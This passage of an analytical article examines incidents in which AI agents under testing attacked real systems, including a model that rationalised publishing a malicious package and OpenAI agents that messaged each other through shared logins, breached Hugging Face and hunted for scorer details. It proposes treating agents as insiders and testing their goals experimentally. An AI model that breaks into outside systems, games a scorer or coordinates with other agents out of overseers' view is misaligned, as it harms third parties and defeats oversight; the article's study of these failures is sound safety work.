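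Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is fair for much of what happened, but not all of it. In the four runs just described, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 realised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. The tasks differed, so these runs are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

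The six runs also don't give an error rate for the staff, because one wrong setting might affect a single run or thousands. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had live internet access, so the share of those runs in which Claude attacked a real organisation is unknown too. It would be 0.6% if 1,000 runs had access and 0.006% if 100,000 did.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security and organisational changes among the consequences. Anthropic later said it was still analysing the incidents and planning an independent review with METR. That review could establish who was responsible for the connection. This matters for prevention because two companies can each assume the other has checked it.

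### Treating AI agents as insiders

Security teams already plan for insiders, people who misuse access that their employer has given them. The agents at OpenAI partly fit this description. OpenAI had given them shared login details for the software store, and they first used the store to exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. They later attacked Hugging Face as outsiders.

An assessment of an insider can consider motivation, capability and opportunity, and each has a rough equivalent for an AI agent:

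| | Employee | AI agent | Example from the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Money, grievance or ideology | What it pursues, especially when its task fails | A passing score on an impossible task |
| Capability | Skills and knowledge | What it can do with a large budget and no safeguards | Finding unknown software flaws |
| Opportunity | Accounts, files and buildings | Tools, logins, networks and other agents | Shared access to a software store |

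*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes human insider risk among the outside sources for checking a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Its example is a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Comparing the agent to a human insider is useful because a safety case could cover the agent's abilities and permissions in detail without considering what would lead it to misuse them.

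METR has proposed a way to collect evidence on that question. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators, ideally independent researchers, would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

Companies can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, which they can't do with an employee. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the breach is a poor guide to how often those commercial products would compromise outside systems. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and a model may behave differently when it can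 talk to other agents.

### Can an AI agent have a motive?

Words such as "motive" could mislead an analyst. A greedy employee is likely to stay greedy in a different office, but a hundredfold change after new instructions suggests that a model's behaviour depends much more on its situation. The agents' own explanations may also be unreliable. Some wrote that helping the others was "altruistic", which might describe what drove them or might just be a phrase learned from human writing. An analyst who took the word literally might expect the agents to be just as generous towards people.

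Investigators can record what an agent tried to achieve without claiming that it has feelings or human psychology. For example, they can note that the agents kept searching for details of the scorer, and that some gave up their own chance of passing to get them. A goal in this sense is a prediction about behaviour, so it can be tested. OpenAI could rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment, tell a random half of the agents exactly how the test is scored, and give the other half no explanation. If the informed agents submitted their flags and stopped attacking, the others were probably looking for details of the scorer. If the informed agents kept breaking into other systems, they had some other goal, and the analyst would need to record a different motive.
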